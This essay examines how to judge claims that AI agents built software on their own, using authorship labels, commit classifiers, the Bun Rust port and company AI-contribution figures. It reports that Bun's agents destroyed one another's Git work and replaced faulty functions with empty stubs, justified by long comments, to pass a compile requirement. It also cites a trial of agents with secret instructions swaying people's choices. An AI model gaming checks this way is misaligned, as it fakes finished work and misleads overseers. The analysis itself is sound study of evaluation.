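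Public counts of agents' work depend heavily on such labels. Amplifying's *Cursor* (2026) attributed 1.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to Cursor's agent as of 9 June 2026, the second-highest total among the 35 agents it tracked. Amplifying treats a count as exact if the agent works through its own account or workflow, and as an estimate if the count relies on what the agent declares about itself. Estimates of several million can vary by 30 to 40 percent from one measurement to the next, so an apparent rise of a third may not reflect any growth. Both kinds of count are minimums because they leave out work without a visible label, such as commits in the projects that forbid agents to mention AI.

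Under the Linux kernel's rules, contributors who used an AI tool should add an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and the model. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, so a person must add it and take responsibility for the change. These lines show who is responsible, but not whether that person designed the change or only read it.

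Other formats label individual lines. Agent Trace, which Cursor published as a draft in January 2026, records whether each range of lines in a file came from a person, a model or a mixture, and can link the range to the conversation that produced it. Git AI, an open-source tool, has coding agents report the lines they insert and stores those reports in notes attached to each commit. It is designed to preserve the labels through squashes and rebases, which would otherwise lose them.

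The link to the conversation is more useful than the line ranges for crediting design, because it lets a reader see what the person asked for. Both formats depend on tools running during the work, so they can't reliably label an old repository. A line pasted in from an unsupported program may also get the wrong label or none.

### Detecting agents without labels

Where labels are missing, investigators have to look for habits. One possible sign is FastRender's use of version 0.17 of a graphics library, released in June 2023, when version 28 was already available. A commenter in nindalf's thread explained that agents often type a version number from memory instead of looking up the current one in the package manager. An old version number therefore suggests that an agent chose the library, which fits Lin's statement that agents chose nearly all the libraries. But people also leave old versions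 in place, so this is weak evidence on its own.

A classifier can combine signs such as message wording, change size and comment density to judge whether a person or an agent made a commit. Its error rate matters most when one kind of commit is rare. Suppose people made 30 of FastRender's 30,000 commits by hand, and a classifier correctly identified 95% of each kind. It would label about 28 human commits correctly, but it would also label about 1,500 agent commits as human.

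| Invented figures | Human commits | Agents' commits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 29,970 |
| Classified as human | about 28 | about 1,500 |

Fewer than 2% of the commits the classifier attributed to humans would actually be theirs. The classifier could give an auditor a shorter list to check against the logs, but it would be useless as proof that somebody had repaired the code by hand.

By contrast, in a project where agents make half the commits, the same classifier would be right about 95% of the time when it called a commit an agent's. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common agents' commits were in the test data. Most classifiers also have to learn from labeled commits, which may differ from the commits of people who remove the labels or rewrite an agent's messages.

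### Who wrote the lines and who chose the design

Even perfect labels would only show who produced the text. Suppose an agent wrote 9,500 of the 10,000 lines in a bookkeeping program, and an engineer wrote the other 500. If her lines include the rule that nobody may delete an entry, they determine how the program stores data, corrects mistakes and calculates totals. The labels would show that the agent wrote 95% of the lines, but they could show the same percentage if she had left all of those choices to the agent.

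In CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), the maintainer of KubeStellar, an open-source project for managing computing clusters, describes an automated system that could eventually operate without the maintainer's involvement. This was possible because instruction files, tests, workflow rules and the record of accepted changes determined the system's behaviour. One program checked the builds every 60 seconds. Another looked for spikes in errors every hour and reported them as issues before users did. An agent could write every line of the fix for such an issue, but a person had decided beforehand which problems the system should look for.

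The agent's share of lines can also understate its part in the work. Lin told Willison that one of FastRender's agents decided to switch JavaScript off while others were still building the engine. No person had asked for this, and such a switch needs very little code, but it determined which websites the browser could display properly.

The percentage can also change without anyone writing new code. `git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line, so if an agent re-indents a 1,000-line file that a person wrote, the tool will by default attribute most of the lines to the agent. To find out who chose the design, an auditor has to trace each important decision back to where it first appeared, whether in the specification, a person's message or the agent's own plan.

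## Judging a claim that an AI built software on its own

Most people who read about an autonomous coding run will not audit its commits, but they still have to decide how much of the announcement to believe. They can follow the procedure below using only public material, and reach a usable answer even when much of that material is missing.

1. State the claim exactly: which model produced what, by when, and whether the announcement means that nobody typed, nobody wrote code or nobody made the design decisions.
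2. List the input package, and mark anything the announcement leaves out as unknown.
3. Verify the product. Run it, or find someone with no stake in it who has, and check whether the tests existed before the run.
4. Ask how many attempts people made, including abandoned ones and attempts with earlier models.
5. Find the interventions. A run record lists them. Without one, look at what the developers write about their problems, because they usually explain how they solved them.
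6. Rewrite the claim in the form "With these inputs, this model did this, in this many attempts."

If a reader can't fill in part of that last sentence, the announcement doesn't support that part of the claim.

### What the agents received for the port of Bun

Bun is a tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in the programming language Zig. He now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used agents, running mostly on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun often leaked memory or crashed because its code released memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust prevents many of these mistakes.

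Sumner writes that one engineer, "closely monitoring" the agents, took 11 days to get from the start to a version that passed every test, so he does not claim that the model worked alone. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a retelling in The Pragmatic Engineer, is less exact. It reports that the agents completed the rewrite in two days. By then they had translated every file, but none of the code compiled. Sumner merged the port into the project's main branch on day 11, and in July Bun still offered it to the public only as a test version. The article also gives about 1,600 compiler errors where Sumner gives about 16,000.

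The largest input was the old program. The agents could read its source code, so they didn't have to work out what Bun should do, how to organise it or, in most places, which algorithms to use. MirrorCode's agents, by contrast, can only run the original program. The Bun team had also already written tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on the Rust version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks.

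Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Sumner chose to translate everything at once because that had worked better when he ported another tool from Go to Zig for Bun's first version. He also decided to keep the old design so his team could still maintain the code, and to split the code into about 100 packages so it would compile faster.

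Rust's compiler needs information about how long each reference to a piece of memory stays valid, which Zig programmers don't write down. Sumner had agents trace how the program used every field of every data structure and propose answers for the difficult fields. Two other agents criticised these proposals, and Sumner read the result before the translation started. He devised the method, but the model did most of the analysis, which is probably its clearest contribution beyond translating the existing code.

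### How Sumner corrected the agents

The agents worked in about 50 loops, each for one job, such as translating files or repairing failed tests. In a typical loop, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their criticism. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

Sumner monitored the loops for most of the 11 days. He read their output and had Claude change a loop when something went wrong. He gives several examples:

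- About two minutes after the full translation began, agents started using Git commands that hid or discarded one another's work. Sumner had the instructions forbid those commands.
- When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.
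- Some tests overloaded the machine, so he limited the memory and processor time they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Limiting the tests only removed an obstacle. The ban on Git commands repaired the harness, although more careful agents might not have needed the ban. The rule about workarounds corrected a fault in the agents' work. That fault was serious because a program full of empty functions can compile and still do nothing.

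Sumner preferred to fix the loops rather than the code they produced, so the claim that nobody wrote the Rust code by hand may be nearly true. But people clearly typed prompts and made design decisions. Sumner doesn't say how many messages he sent, and he introduces the longest prompt he quotes with "something like this", so readers can't count the interventions or check their wording.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Bun's Rust port as careful engineering with AI as a "multiplier", and contrasts it with the fantasy of typing one prompt and waiting for a miracle. This is a good defence of Sumner, and also a reason not to credit the port to the model alone.

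Sumner describes one port and doesn't say whether anyone had tried it with an earlier model. Early in the work, he wrote on Hacker News that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". He later explained in the same discussion that the code had more than 16,000 compiler errors at the time. If he had thrown the code out, few people would have heard about the result.

### What later checks and critics found

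Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that the final version passed every test on six platforms, that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked the tests were running. His chart shows that the four runs before the final one failed on at least five of the six platforms, either because new changes kept breaking things or because some tests were unreliable. Earlier runs had passed on the same five platforms, so the final pass was not a single lucky result.

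The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have) and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust's compiler removed a step from the released version because it was inside a check meant only for debugging. In another, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code allowed up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit.

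One commenter on Hacker News had more confidence in the method of a different project, whose developers used a language model to help write a conventional program that then translated the code. Such a program makes the same mistake everywhere, so the mistake is easier to find than a placeholder that one agent left in one file.

After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and began feeding random input to Bun's parsers around the clock. These checks are useful, but they come from the company that owns both Bun and the model. Willison (2026) did a small independent check of Sumner's statement that Claude Code, which millions of people use, had run on the Rust version since June. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. This confirms that Anthropic relies on the port, but it doesn't show how good the code is.

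Sumner says he read a lot of the Rust code beside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, so a commenter on the discussion site Tildes wasn't quite right to object that he had merged the whole rewrite "with no human review". But he can't have read all of it. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, so even at 12 hours a day for all 11 days, he would have had to read more than one and a half lines a second. The commenter's other complaint, that the switch ruined other people's unfinished changes to the Zig code, seems fair however similar the two versions look.

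In *I've Given Up on Bun*, Hulk in Public also criticises the process rather than either language. The post quotes the proposal to merge the port, which promised a blog post with details "soon". Sumner published his account eight weeks after the merge, and until then users had to judge the port without it.

A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on the Zig forum Ziggit, argues that about $160,000 did not buy a finished rewrite, because turning the result into normal Rust code will add to the cost. Sumner agrees that this work remains. About 4% of the code is in blocks where the compiler relaxes its safety checks, and he expects that share to fall. He doesn't claim to have produced idiomatic Rust for that price, so the objection doesn't contradict him.

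In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, recalls that in Sumner's early years in the Zig community, Sumner moved fast and learned a great deal but got mediocre engineering results. If the original Bun had weaknesses for that reason, a faithful port would copy them, and they would count against the original code rather than the model.

The procedure's last step then gives something like this:

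Agents running mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun into Rust. They had Bun's source code, about 60,000 existing tests, a porting guide and a harness in which agents reviewed every change. An engineer who knew the program very well supervised and corrected them. After 11 days and about $165,000 of model use, the translation passed all the tests but had at least 19 regressions. The engineer reports one attempt.

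The result is still remarkable. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work, and says they would never have done it. The model deserves credit for translating the code, repairing thousands of errors and working out how long references stay valid. People supplied the design, chose Rust and set the standard for a finished program.

### Company-wide figures

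A company can also make a claim about all its work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, gives a later figure of more than 90%, which Anthropic published in November.

Like authorship labels on single lines, these percentages show who wrote the text, not who chose the design. The share also has fewer than 10 points left to rise, so it can't measure much further progress.

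Anthropic's other well-known figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues still cited the August figure in November. It comes from a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 4, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close human direction, and people make the decisions and join the pieces together. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured part was fully autonomous.

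The Bun port could reasonably count as "AI leads", because the agents carried the task from a general request to a working program, or as "AI collaborates", because Sumner watched them closely and changed their instructions. Rating thousands of tasks involves many choices like this, and a small change in the rule could change the 26% figure substantially. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Independent people would have to rate a sample of the same work to show whether the models' ratings are too generous or too strict.

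Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of OpenAI's successful 4-to-8-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November.

| Figure | What it is a share or amount of | Human help it allows |
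|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 90% of code | Merged code | Any amount |
| Anthropic: 26% led by Claude | AI research and development | Supervision, correction and approval |
| OpenAI: over half needed intervention | Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks | This is what the figure counts |
| OpenAI: 5.7 agent workdays | Agent effort per human workday | Any amount |

If an agent does nearly all of a task and an engineer corrects it once, Anthropic would count the task toward its 26% as work that Claude led, while OpenAI would count it toward its share of tasks that needed a person. We therefore can't tell from 26% and "over half" which company's agents are more independent.

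OpenAI's figure also leaves out failures. If agents attempt 100 tasks, "over half" of their successes need help whether they succeed at 60 and need help with 33 of those, or succeed at 90 and need help with 50. They succeed alone at 27 tasks in the first case and 40 in the second.

Company averages can also hide a lot of autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may be involved in most work on average while agents lead every task in one line of research. They also describe a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. If engineers approve agents' proposals that readily, the agents are making more of the decisions than the words "people approve" suggest.

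### What an assisted demonstration can show

Evaluators disagree about how much weight to give a success like the Bun port when people helped. Kapoor and colleagues defend assisted demonstrations. They argue that a CAPTCHA, a usage limit or a badly designed button can make an agent fail a benchmark task it could otherwise do, and that an evaluator can clear such obstacles by hand in a single task but not in hundreds. They also argue that a large sample is needed only to estimate an average, and that one success is enough to give the early warning they want.

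Critics object that one selected success shows neither reliability nor autonomy. Kapoor and colleagues concede much of this. They say such demonstrations can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. They also report that human intervention often decided whether the runs they surveyed succeeded.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions.

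| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What the Bun port provides |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do this at all, with help? | One well-documented success | A good answer |
| How often would it succeed? | Many attempts, with the failures included | One reported attempt |
| How much could it do without people? | Attempts with fixed inputs and no later messages | Almost nothing |

The statistics support the critics on reliability. A model with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding at its only attempt, so one success rules out only lower rates than that, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the team made 20 attempts and published a success, the lowest rate *p* that remains plausible is given by

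$$1-(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.0026$$

In that case the success is compatible with a model that fails 997 times in 1,000.

The defenders' argument works only for incidental help. It covers Sumner's trouble with disk space, but not his rule about workarounds, which changed what the agents accepted as finished work. The port therefore shows the most the model can do with an expert supervisor. That is still an early warning, because many companies have an engineer who knows an old program well and would like it in another language.

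### Errors in both directions

Hidden steering makes a model look more capable than it is. If Sumner had published only the code and the number of agents, readers would have assumed that the agents had avoided empty functions on their own. A poor specification or harness has the opposite effect. If Sumner had not banned the Git commands, the agents might have kept destroying one another's work, and an observer could have concluded that the model could not port a large program.

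Either error can distort a forecast. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities, measured by the length of the tasks models can complete, double roughly every four months. Suppose hidden steering makes a model appear to handle tasks four times as long as it can handle alone. That is two doublings, so a forecast based on this result will be about eight months too early. If a poor harness instead makes the model appear limited to tasks a quarter as long as it could handle, the forecast will be about eight months too late, and the first good harness will look like a sudden improvement in the model.

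For safety thresholds, overestimating a model and underestimating it have unequal consequences. A developer that overestimates a model adds safeguards before they are needed, which takes time and money and may make people take the next warning less seriously. A developer that underestimates it may release it without safeguards it needs, and discover this only when somebody builds a better harness. Tests for misuse therefore need to use the best inputs an attacker could assemble. To assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems, developers need to know what the model does without supervision, which they can't learn from a record that leaves out human corrections.

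One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how much of its progress the company attributes to AI. Its safety policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet this definition. They also cite an assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before and that internal AI systems were likely contributing. The doubling alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power. Readers can't work out AI's share because Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far.

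### Repeating the run

The strongest check on a claim is for another team to repeat the run with the same inputs. For Bun, that team would need the old code and tests, the porting guide, the exact text of the loops, and the same version of the model. Before Sumner published his account, a commenter on Hacker News suggested that Anthropic put all the hidden prompting work in a public repository and let everyone try to replicate the result.

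The team would also have to decide what to do about Sumner's corrections. It could put them all in the starting instructions and send no further messages, which would test whether the written inputs are enough. Or it could leave them out and put a different engineer in charge, which would test how much the port depended on Sumner's knowledge of Bun.

At Sumner's prices, five repeats would cost about $825,000, plus the pay of anyone who supervised them. Five successes would rule out only success rates below about 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Repeats also become harder to interpret over time because the finished Rust code is public. An agent with internet access could copy it, and future models may have seen it in training. Outsiders may also be unable to use Sumner's pre-release model.

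Outsiders could check narrower claims without repeating the whole run. If Anthropic published the logs, they could look for any interventions missing from Sumner's account. Kapoor and colleagues point out that publishing logs lets others verify the conclusions, even though it doesn't make a run repeatable. A team could also repeat only one stage, by giving new agents the code from the point when every file was in Rust but nothing compiled, and seeing whether the agents could get it working without a supervisor.

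Small projects are much easier to repeat. Repeating the building stage of Kapoor and colleagues' App Store run 20 times would cost about $500, at $25 each. The repeats could stop just before submission, as the team's dry runs did, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. If all 20 succeeded, they would rule out success rates below about 86%. That would be much better evidence of reliability than anyone has for the Bun port, though for a far easier task.
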